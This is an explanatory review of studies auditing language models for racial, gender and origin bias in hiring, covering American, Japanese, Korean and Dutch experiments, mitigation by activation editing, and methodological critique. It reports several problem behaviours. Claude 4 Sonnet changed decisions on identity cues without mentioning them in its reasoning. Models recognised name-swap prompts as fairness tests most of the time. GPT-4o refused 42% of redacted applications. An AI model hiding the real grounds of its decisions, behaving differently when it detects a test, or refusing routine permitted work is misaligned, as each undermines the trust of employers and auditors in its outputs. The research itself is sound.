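(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it. The table uses the later date.)

Of the 14 models, seven favoured Black names, six showed no reliable gap, and only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Nine models favoured women, and only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men.

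GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. That may be a coincidence, because those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants and GPT-3.5-turbo approved nine in ten. Only Llama-3.1-8B has a larger racial gap than the employers, and it is in the opposite direction. The gender results are less similar to the human ones. The employers' average gap was close to zero, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by nearly six points.

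Gao and colleagues suggest that the 2023 model reproduced the bias in its training text, that later post-training overcorrected, and that developers have since adjusted post-training towards neutrality. The evidence for the first step is a single model. The evidence for the move towards neutrality is mostly GPT-5.4-mini, since GLM-5.1 came out a month later with the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. After 2023, the differences between models are much clearer than any trend over time. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B came out in the same month, and their racial gaps differ by 2.4 points. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, released four months after Llama-3.1-8B, has almost no racial gap.

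The researchers also report that models favouring White names tend to favour men, and suggest that a single post-training mechanism shifts both preferences. This pattern again depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. The published race and gender gaps correlate at about 0.3 across the thirteen models that have both, but the correlation falls to roughly zero (−0.07) without that model.

### Earlier studies that disagree

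In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions. Each résumé got one name, so they compared average scores between groups instead of scores for the same résumé under different names. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100 and was given no information about the job except its title.

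Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. The average difference between Black and White applicants was 0.07 points, because the differences for Black women and Black men nearly cancelled out. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80 points, about 35% would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than White men with similar résumés, and Black men 1.4 percentage points less likely. Such small score differences can matter because GPT-3.5 mostly gave multiples of five, so an average difference of 0.3 points probably means that a few résumés in every hundred moved by five points.

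The published version (2025) added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all since superseded by newer models. In a summary for VoxDev, the team reports that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men below White men, although elsewhere in the summary it describes both patterns as consistent across all five. Four of these models date from 2024, when, according to Gao and colleagues, models had stopped favouring White applicants. Gao and colleagues do not report racial gaps separately for men and women, so their averages could hide a penalty for Black men offset by an advantage for Black women.

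An older study found a much stronger preference for White applicants, but it tested embedding models rather than models that answer questions. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three of these models, all derived from Mistral 7B and among the best open ones in April 2024. They embedded 571 job descriptions and 554 résumés under different names, then shortlisted the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description.

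White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men did better than women in 51.9% and worse in 11.1%. White men did better than Black men in all 27 combinations of model and occupation.

However, the direction of the bias depended on how the researchers chose the names. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, which matches the ratio of White to Black people in the American population. When Wilson and Caliskan instead used White names that were about as rare as the Black ones, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in only 22.2%. The main test is closer to what real applicants would experience, since their names do differ in frequency. The matched test comes closer to separating race from familiarity, but it is imperfect because matching the rarer Black names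 required White names such as Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older man.

### Newer models or different tasks?

If the model's release date explained the disagreement, researchers testing the same model should agree. They don't. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, had GPT-3.5-turbo and eleven other models score how well a résumé matched a job, from 1 to 10, and found no clear racial or gender bias in it. With two studies from earlier sections, that makes five different sets of results for models called GPT-3.5:

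| Study | Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no on a short profile | Favours men | Favours White names |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Favours women | Black men lower, Black women higher |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5, usually with an interview | Favours women | Favours non-White applicants |
| Iso and colleagues | Match score from 1 to 10 | No clear bias | No clear bias |
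| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Higher for men | Less consistent than gender |

This may be partly because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5 under nearly the same name. But two audits described in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* used the same dated version for hiring tasks, and one found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none. So the task, the résumés or the statistical method must be able to change the result even when the model stays the same. The mix of jobs may also matter, as it did in the PNAS study. In *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), GPT gave women lower scores for jobs held mostly by men, and gave people of colour lower scores in more White-dominated fields.

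A model's release date probably still matters. Iso and colleagues gave the same applications to successive versions of several models. Llama 1 showed gender bias in about 60% of occupations and racial bias in about 80%, while Llama 3 and 3.1 showed almost none. Yi, a Chinese model family, also improved, but bias persisted in all three versions of Mistral 7B. Llama 1 was also close to chance at telling suitable résumés from unsuitable ones, so its successors became better at the task as well as less biased. The study's statistical method may exaggerate the progress because it sets weak effects to exactly zero, and it could easily miss a gap the size of the one Gao and colleagues found.

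The best evidence on how scoring applicants differs from choosing between them comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). The study used the same profiles and names throughout and changed the question. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage. For hiring, they put 12 profiles under 40 names and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no shortlisting decision, or a ranking of four candidates with ties allowed. They tested two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They ran the tests in the months before September 2026, mostly with reasoning switched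 off.

The direction did not reverse in the hiring ratings, where Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The callback gap was 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The rankings showed no detectable difference, and a larger follow-up ruled out a hiring penalty for Black names as large as 0.067 places, the largest penalty in the charity study. By comparison, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places.

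Side-by-side tests of identical résumés may no longer be useful with models like these. When the four candidates differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models tied them every time. When later asked in an open question what these requests were for, the models called them fairness tests 89% of the time. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on candidates of varying quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level and position. The models volunteered that these were fairness tests only 2% of the time. This design allowed ties, so it doesn't show what happens when an employer makes a model choose between two equal finalists, as Rozado's test did.

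These are the newest models in any of the audits here, but most of their developers have already released successors. No published test on this scale appears to cover the models released in autumn 2026 yet. An average over five models can also hide a biased one. *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026) gave several models the same résumés under different names and found 29 significant differences between groups in Nvidia's Nemotron, but none in MiniMax, DeepSeek or GPT-OSS. Nemotron gave one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

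### Adding details about the company

Gao and colleagues told the models which firm was hiring but not what it wanted. Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details of what the firm wanted in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They put names suggesting Black or White men or women on real IT résumés and asked the models for a yes-or-no interview decision. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

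In the simple version, these instructions kept the difference in interview rates between Black and White applicants below two points. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points, though some combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

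Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the identity signal changed, and it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning about them.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was causing the gap, so they deleted it, but the gap stayed about the same size. The prompt still contained the instructions not to discriminate, which may have contributed by drawing attention to race and gender. The prompts also usually lacked a detailed job description, so they were only relatively realistic. Still, the experiment shows that an employer who finds no gap with a bare prompt can't assume the model will behave the same way once the prompt describes the company.

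### Removing the signal inside the model

Since instructions proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Earlier research had found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a particular direction in this space of numbers. The researchers used this in four steps:

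1. They ran the model on invented texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to get a direction *u* of length one.
3. They measured where each group's average lay along *u* and took the midpoint, *m*.
4. While the model read a résumé, they replaced every activation *v* with a new one:

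new activation = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*) *u*

The product *v* · *u* is the activation's position along the direction *u*. The formula sets that position to *m* for every applicant and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to *u* unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

In the four edited open models, the gaps usually fell below one point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names and signalled race only through a college affiliation, such as Emory or Morehouse, a historically Black college. This suggests the models had been inferring race from the college, although colleges differ in other ways too.

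The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by less than half a point for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. It changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in settings where the models had shown no bias. Neither check measures whether an edited model still picks the best candidates. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of GPT-4o or Claude don't have. Karvonen and Marks built directions only for race (Black versus White) and gender (men versus women), so employers in other countries would need new ones for the groups that matter there.

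### The wording of the advert

The wording of the job advert can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) varied this wording and asked six small open models how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate, from 1 to 10. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 8B, Phi 3 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Most were already old when the study appeared in September 2026.

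To test for gender bias, the researchers compared 20 adverts full of words such as "competitive" and "decisive" with 20 that used words such as "supportive". Women scored an average of 6.72 for the competitive adverts and 7.53 for the supportive ones, while men scored 6.85 and 7.11. The researchers call this a penalty for women in competitive jobs, but women scored only 0.13 points below men for those jobs and 0.42 above them for the supportive ones. Different job titles in the two sets could have explained the result, but a similar pattern appeared when the researchers gave the models only the job descriptions.

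In the test for racial bias, each job title had two descriptions. One stressed equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be code for hiring people like the existing staff.

| Candidate's stated race | Equal-opportunity wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

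The "cultural fit" wording lowered Black candidates' scores the most, but this only erased their 1.3-point lead over White candidates. With that wording, Mistral was the only one of the six models to score non-White candidates below White ones, by 1.27 points. An auditor using equal-opportunity adverts would have missed Mistral's gap.

These effects are probably larger than an employer would see. The prompt explicitly gave the candidate's race or gender and otherwise only that the person was exploring new jobs, so the models had almost no other information to use. Recommending a job to someone is also a different task from screening applicants. An and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 full résumés and real adverts, and the pattern of scores held whether or not the advert included an equal-opportunity statement. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions instead of the advert and at first seemed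 to find a large effect, but it disappeared once they compared names on the same applications.

Even so, researchers can't assume that any advert is neutral, and leaving out the text, as Gao and colleagues did, could also affect the result. A fixed scenario ensures that a difference between two models doesn't come from different applications, but the same model might still look fairer with another advert. An employer choosing between models would learn more by testing them on its own adverts, with the prompt and settings it plans to use.

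## Japan: a translated and localised résumé experiment

The American experiments leave open whether models treat men and women the same way when the applicant, the employer and the instructions are Japanese. In June 2026, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since superseded all five.

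Japan is a useful test case because its employers have long preferred men for senior jobs. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, women hold about 11% of managerial posts, and around 42% of companies have no female managers. Many employers hire people into either a management track or a clerical track, and women have mostly been in the clerical one. In April 2026, the trade-union confederation 連合 (Rengo) surveyed 1,000 people aged 15 to 29 who had recently applied for jobs (*就職差別に関する調査2026*). Of these, 36% said they had felt sex discrimination, and 39% of that group said employers had hired men and women for different types of job. A model that learned these patterns from Japanese text might favour men, at least for management posts.

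### The American résumés behind the test

The résumés came from *JobFair*, which used 300 résumés in 2024 to test ten models for gender bias. Certified résumé writers at the website LiveCareer had written them for real applicants. *JobFair* removed names and other signs of gender, and kept 100 medium-length résumés each from healthcare, finance and construction.

JobFair gave the models three versions of each résumé, one labelled "Gender: Male", one labelled "Gender: Female" and one with no label, and the models scored each version from 0 to 10. It used labels rather than names because a name such as Tyrone also suggests a social background. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mistral Large, all since superseded.

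All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro and the two Llama models, seven of the ten, significantly favoured the female versions in at least one industry. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all three. The team also cut the résumés to roughly 10%, 40% and 60% of their content. If a model uses gender to guess at missing qualifications, the gender gap should change as the résumé gets longer. The gap didn't detectably change for eight of the ten models.

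### Making an American résumé Japanese

Hoffstedde and colleagues adapted this material in five steps:

1. They drew 30 finance and 30 healthcare résumés at random.
2. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each one in formal Japanese as a *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese résumé. It had a career summary, work history, education, qualifications and a humble self-introduction of about 200 characters that stressed what the applicant could contribute to the organisation. Claude had to keep the qualifications and add no new information.
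3. They put each résumé under 12 men's and 12 women's names.
4. They entered each applicant for two jobs at a fictional Japanese company. Finance applicants applied to be a finance manager and a secretary, and healthcare applicants a doctor and a nurse. The study treated the first job in each sector as management-track and the second as clerical.
5. They asked each model, in Japanese, for scores from 1 to 10 on role relevance, experience, fit with Japanese workplace culture and the application overall.

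The names needed the most care. The researchers started from an analysis of 15,058 names of children born in Japan between 2008 and 2022, which had found that the best guide to gender was the last mora combined with the last written character. A mora is the unit of timing in Japanese, usually a short syllable. Hina (陽菜), for example, ends in *na* written with 菜, a typical ending for a girl's name, while Souta (蒼太) ends in *ta* written with 太, a typical ending for a boy's. The researchers kept only names with strongly gendered endings, dropped any whose pronunciation both sexes use, and paired the most common remaining girls' and boys' names by rank.

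Every applicant had the surname Sato, the most common in Japan, so the surname cannot cause a difference between men and women. A common surname also doesn't draw attention. But the experiment can't show whether the gender gap would be the same with a rarer surname or one that suggests foreign origin.

The given names come from data on children, the oldest of whom turned 18 in 2026, but the résumés describe experienced finance and healthcare workers. Japanese naming fashions have changed a good deal since the late twentieth century, so models may associate these names with young people. If they do, the test may be measuring how models treat young men and women, or how they respond to a name that doesn't match the career.

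The conversion also changed the résumés' language and layout much more than the careers they described. The schools, types of employer and job titles remained American, and a healthcare worker's résumé from the United States is unlikely to mention a Japanese medical licence. Hoffstedde and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the gap, because the same text appears under both names. The American details can't create a gap by themselves, but they could change its size. For example, a model might respond differently to a woman's name on a résumé that included ten years in a Japanese company's clerical track.

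Claude scored résumés it had written itself, which raises a similar concern. It doesn't seem to have favoured them, since its average score was about 3.8, while the other four models averaged between 6.5 and 7.0.

### A small advantage for women

Résumés with women's names received overall scores 0.162 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203), as if a woman's name added a point to one résumé in six. Scores from a single model had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 to 1.7, so the gap corresponds to an ordinary Cohen's d of about 0.11. Rozado found a very similar d of 0.09 when models scored English CVs one at a time.

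The standardised within-pair difference, d_z, varied much more between models:

| Model | d_z in favour of women |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.343 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.153 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 (not significant) |

The study describes the bias as robust across all five models, but it is only statistically significant in four.

Women had an advantage in all four jobs. It was largest for secretaries (d_z of 0.264) and smallest for nurses (0.171), with doctors and finance managers in between. Secretaries and nurses are both mostly women, so the advantage didn't simply follow the gender makeup of the job, whereas it did in the PNAS study of American occupations. Four jobs are too few to rule out such a pattern, though.

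Women also scored 0.141 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. Hoffstedde and colleagues take this as a sign that the models apply a general preference for diversity instead of knowledge of Japanese companies. A simpler possible explanation is that each model gave all four scores in a single answer, so a slightly better impression of the applicant could have raised all of them, including the one for culture.

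The researchers then added an instruction to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender". The average gap fell only from 0.162 to 0.137 points, and the change was not statistically significant. Even a reduction of 0.068 points, the most favourable end of the confidence interval, would have left more than half of the gap. In Llama, d_z rose from 0.072 to 0.125 and became significant. They tested only this instruction, so another might work better, but the result agrees with what Karvonen and Marks found in English.

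### Why the main result has 2,976 pairs

Combining sixty résumés, two jobs, twelve name pairs and five models gives 7,200 pairs. At two requests per pair, three conditions of that size add up to the study's total of 43,200 requests. However, Hoffstedde and colleagues report only 2,976 pairs for the main result and don't explain the difference.

The widths of the confidence intervals imply 576 pairs for Llama and 600 for each of the other models, a total of 2,976. The full design, with twelve name pairs, would give each model 1,440 (60 × 2 × 12). Only five of the name pairs have the same number of morae in both names, such as Haruto and Honoka with three each, and using only those would give 600 (60 × 2 × 5). The main analysis therefore probably used only those five name pairs, to keep name length from affecting the comparison, and lost 24 of Llama's pairs for some other reason. This is a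 guess from the arithmetic, as the paper reports a statistical adjustment for name length and doesn't mention leaving out any names.

Failed requests are a less likely explanation, because the separate results for finance and healthcare have narrower intervals that match all 7,200 pairs. The omission also seems to have made little difference to the size of the gap, since the d_z was 0.232 in finance and 0.192 in healthcare, compared with 0.219 in the main analysis. But if the guess is right, the main result depends on ten names instead of 24, which makes it weaker evidence about Japanese names in general.

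### What removing the name can show

In the third condition, the researchers replaced every name with a placeholder using OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open model that detects personal information. In this analysis, women scored 0.139 points higher than men when names were visible, and redaction reduced that advantage by 0.135 points. Hoffstedde and colleagues call this the clearest evidence yet of how the bias works.

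The disappearance of the gap when names were redacted is weaker evidence than it seems, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. Without it, the two prompts were identical, so any remaining gap would have been random variation, however the models treat gender. The researchers acknowledge this in their results, but still use the disappearance to argue that the name is the main source of gender information. The original name swap had already shown that the name caused the gap, and redaction can't show how the models would have responded to other clues about gender.

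The condition is more useful as a measure of random variation. Even at temperature zero, the models gave identical prompts different scores 17% of the time. The differences between those scores had a standard deviation of 0.572, compared with about 0.74 in the main analysis, where the names differed. The comparison is rough because only the second figure includes GPT-4o. Much of the variation behind d_z is therefore unrelated to names, and some of the differences between models in the table may only reflect how consistently each model scores.

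Apart from removing the gender gap, redaction also hardly changed the scores. If the statistical model used men as the reference group, as is common, men scored about the same with and without a name. Women's names would then have raised scores, rather than men's names lowering them. The same comparison using JobFair's unlabelled résumés gave mixed results. Sometimes only the female label raised scores, and sometimes only the male label lowered them.

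An employer that filters out names may still leave other signs of gender in an application. In Rengo's survey, 74.2% of applicants said that an employer had asked for their sex on an application form, down from 80.5% in 2023. The *rirekisho* also normally includes a photograph, and even hobbies can hint at gender. The test résumés had none of these direct signals. Researchers could fill in the sex field on both versions, redact the names and measure the remaining gap. This could show whether bias persists after names are removed, which the test that Hoffstedde and colleagues ran could not.

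The name filter caught every name, but this was easy because each name appeared on a labelled line and there were only one surname and 24 given names. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused 42% of the redacted applications. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to a conflict between the placeholder and the model's safety filter. They didn't try a different placeholder, such as "Candidate A", so the cause is uncertain.

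The redaction analysis covers only four models because it excludes GPT-4o, which had the largest gap. The refusals couldn't have depended on the applicant's gender, since the prompts no longer contained it. But an employer using the same setup would have had no score for about four in ten applicants, and refusals might be more common for some kinds of résumé than others.

### Did the Japanese setting make a difference?

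The experiment shows that a preference for women can appear in a Japanese setting. It doesn't show whether that setting made the preference larger or smaller, because the researchers didn't run the same résumés, jobs and scoring in English. They changed the prompt language, names, résumé format and employer at once.

Earlier English tests are an imperfect substitute. In JobFair, which used the same pool of résumés, GPT-4o was among the most biased models and Llama 3 70B among the least. GPT-4o and a later Llama of the same size are also at opposite ends of the Japanese results, which would make sense if the choice of model mattered more than the language. But in Gao and colleagues' English test, Llama 3.3 70B slightly favoured women and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gap, the reverse of their order in Japanese. That test asked for a yes or no instead of a score, so the reversal may have nothing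 to do with language.

Localising the test one step at a time would show which change affected the within-pair difference. Researchers could start by putting the names Haruto and Honoka Sato on the original English résumés, with English instructions and the same two jobs. They could then translate the instructions, then the résumé, then rearrange it as a *rirekisho*, and finally replace the American career with a Japanese one, measuring the difference after each step. The effect of changing the names would need a separate comparison, because no American name is an exact equivalent of Honoka.

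### Models adapted or built in Japan and Korea

All five models came from American or Chinese developers, and Hoffstedde and colleagues note that Japanese ones might behave differently. The closest hiring test of this is *採用決定タスクを用いたLLMの年齢バイアス検出*, by 岡部 (Okabe), 榎本 (Enomoto) and colleagues (2026). They tested Swallow, an 8-billion-parameter model that researchers in Tokyo had adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1. Swallow received a name, an age band, a job title and a statement of how well the applicant met the requirements, but no résumé. It wrote an email accepting or rejecting the applicant, and a second model sorted the emails. The test used 230,400 prompts in each language.

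| Names | English prompt: women | English prompt: men | Japanese prompt: women | Japanese prompt: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25.7% | 24.1% | 29.4% | 29.2% |
| Hispanic | 24.2% | 23.9% | 29.4% | 26.4% |
| Japanese | 25.7% | 25.5% | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 26.3% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 26.9% |

Swallow accepted women slightly more often in every group. For Japanese names, the difference was 0.2 points in English and 0.6 in Japanese, and both could easily be due to chance.

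More strikingly, Japanese names did slightly worse than White ones in English but about four points better in Japanese. The model was the same, so the prompts must have caused this change, but their language may not be the only reason. The Japanese prompts left the foreign names in Latin letters, so those applicants also stood out because of the script.

Age mattered more than gender. In Japanese, the youngest applicants had an acceptance rate 5.4 percentage points higher than the oldest, compared with 2.6 points in English. Here too the translation wasn't exact, because "early career" became a word for a newcomer and "late career" became "veteran". The instructions on writing style had a much larger effect than age or gender. With the Japanese prompt, Swallow accepted 46% of applicants when told to write neutrally and 11% when told to be cautious and mention concerns about unusual backgrounds.

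The nearest evidence on models built in the region comes from a personality questionnaire. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in January 2026, including HyperCLOVA X, from Korea, and Syn-Pro, which a Korean and a Japanese company developed for the Japanese market. The prompt cast the model as a hiring manager who had already hired Candidate A, gave only the candidate's sex, and asked the model to rate the candidate on 100 statements about personality. The main results concern emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The table reports Cohen's d, and a positive number means the model rated women as more emotional.

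| Model | English | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The three American models stereotyped much more than the three Asian ones in all of these languages. Whether the American models amplify stereotypes outside English depends on the comparison. Choi and colleagues say they do, based on comparing each result with the gap between men's and women's self-descriptions in the relevant country, which is 0.98 in the United States but only 0.41 in Korea and 0.47 in Japan. Compared with how they did in English, GPT and Gemini stereotyped less in Korean and Japanese, and only Claude stereotyped more.

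Cohen's d is also hard to compare between humans and models because its standard deviation measures different things. In the human data it reflects differences between people, but for a model it only reflects how much the answers vary when researchers repeat the same question. A consistent model can therefore get a high d from a small difference in ratings.

These results don't show whom the models would hire, because the prompt had already settled the hiring decision. A model could describe women as more anxious and still give them higher scores. Developing a model locally doesn't guarantee low bias. *JBBQ*, a Japanese question-answering test of stereotypes, found that larger open Japanese models answered more accurately but had higher bias scores.

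### Is alignment training the cause?

Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the preference for women is a fundamental property of how developers align models (the part of post-training intended to make them behave well). They base this on the preference persisting when the experiment moved to a male-dominated business culture, and on its being strongest in the three commercial Western models, which they say had extensive alignment training.

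That evidence fits the explanation but hardly tests it. All five models had gone through post-training, so the study could not compare them with models that had not. The two models with the smallest gaps are also the two with openly available weights, and one of them, Llama, is American. With only five models, the pattern could reflect training data, size or how consistently each model scores. The researchers write that their design cannot identify a cause, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of their conclusion.

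GPT-3.5-turbo is one counterexample, since it had gone through post-training but favoured men in the test by Gao and colleagues. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested several mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job adverts from India. According to eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025), these models were more likely to recommend men than equally qualified women, especially for higher-paid jobs. They had presumably been post-trained too, since they could follow the instructions.

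So post-training doesn't always produce a preference for women, although it may well have done so in GPT-4o or Claude. Testing this would require giving the same Japanese résumés to a base model and its post-trained version.

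## Dutch and German: names, stated origin and locally trained models

The main Japanese experiment gave every applicant the same surname, so it couldn't test for bias by origin. There is strong evidence of such bias among human employers in the Netherlands. *Foreigners need not apply* (2015), by the Dutch government's social research institute, SCP, describes a correspondence experiment in the region around The Hague. Three equivalent fictitious candidates applied for each vacancy: one native Dutch, one of Moroccan background and one Hindustani (a group mostly of Indian descent from Suriname). According to DutchNews.nl (2015), employers invited 34% of applicants with Dutch names to an interview, 23% of those with Hindustani names and 19% of those with Moroccan names. These gaps of 11 and 15 percentage points are far larger than the 2.1-point callback gap that Kline and colleagues found between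 Black and White names in the United States.

Employers also respond to signals other than names. In a German field experiment, the economist Doris Weichselbaumer compared applications from a woman with a German name, a woman with a Turkish name, and the same Turkish-named woman wearing a headscarf in her photograph. The headscarf reduced callbacks more than the Turkish name did. The Dutch and German tests of language models omit this signal because they use only text and don't mention religion.

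### A benchmark with one-sentence applicants

*A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of hiring prompts that anyone can run on a new model to test for bias by gender and country of origin. The project began with Burema's master's thesis, *Evaluating Dutch Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), for which Burema wrote the prompts by hand in Dutch. The model has to decide whether to hire the applicant, whereas most correspondence experiments measure interview invitations, which come earlier in the hiring process.

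The prompts either state the applicant's origin or gender or give only a first name. The City of Amsterdam's *Dutch LLM Overview*, a guide to models for government use, gives examples from what appears to be the same benchmark. In one, a person with extensive experience is interviewing for a job as a data scientist, and the prompt includes no résumé. The explicit version calls the applicant Surinamese, Moroccan or Dutch, or a man, a woman or non-binary. The other version gives only a first name, such as Avinash, Yassine or Daan.

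Burema and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Dutch-adapted Geitje-7B-Ultra and EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, a model built for European languages. The two commercial models date from 2024, and newer ones have superseded them. All four showed some bias, and their decisions also depended on how the prompt was written.

Amsterdam's results show roughly how large the bias is in two of these models. The city tested 27 models in Dutch and reported the difference between the highest and lowest group hiring rates. The table shows ten of the models.

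| Model | Largest gap by origin (points) | Largest gap by gender (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Falcon3-7B | 8 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 12 | 3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 13 | 8 |

The bias in GPT-4o-mini and EuroLLM is probably small on average, though it could be larger with particular wordings. GPT-4o and GPT-5 have much larger gaps by origin than GPT-4o-mini, so newer or more capable models aren't necessarily more neutral.

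These figures don't show which group did best, so an eight-point gap could favour Moroccan applicants or Dutch ones. The difference between the highest and lowest rate also tends to grow with the number of groups, even by chance alone, which makes the origin column look worse than the gender column. A gap of zero may only mean that the model hires nearly everyone, which would be understandable when the only information about the applicants is that they have extensive experience. Llama-3.1-8B has no gap here, yet it had the largest racial gap of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested in English.

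Amsterdam tested Qwen3-32B in its ordinary form and in a compressed one that stores its internal numbers less precisely. The gender gap was 6 points in the ordinary version and 2 in the compressed version. Differences of a few points between two models in the table may therefore have little to do with how their developers trained them.

The benchmark also covers only a small part of what Dutch authorities worry about. According to *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a study of models for Dutch government use, Amsterdam recognises sixteen protected grounds, including religion, postal code, residence status and social class. The study also treats it as an open question whether a good score on a bias benchmark leads to fairer decisions in government work.

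### Stating the origin or implying it

Amsterdam reports one figure per model, combining the explicit prompts with the names. The best evidence on how the two differ in Dutch is *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), a study carried out with the Dutch benefits agency UWV. It used 70 short scenarios that each ended in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a mortgage, a patent or parole. Only two were about job offers, so the study tests decisions in general more than hiring.

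The researchers varied the person's age, gender and background, in English and in Dutch. They either stated the gender and background or implied them with one of four names per group. They recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (both since superseded) gave to "yes", rather than counting answers. The probability can reveal a preference too weak to change the answer. The table shows the difference between the most and least favoured of the six backgrounds, averaged over all 70 scenarios.

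| Model and prompt language | Background stated (points) | Background implied by name (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5, Dutch | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, English | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, Dutch | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Stating the background produced a larger difference than giving a name every time. The same was true of gender when GPT-3.5 answered in Dutch. In scenarios where the model was not already almost certain of its answer, women were 10.6 points more likely than men to get a "yes" if the prompt stated their gender, but only 4.5 points more likely if it gave a name.

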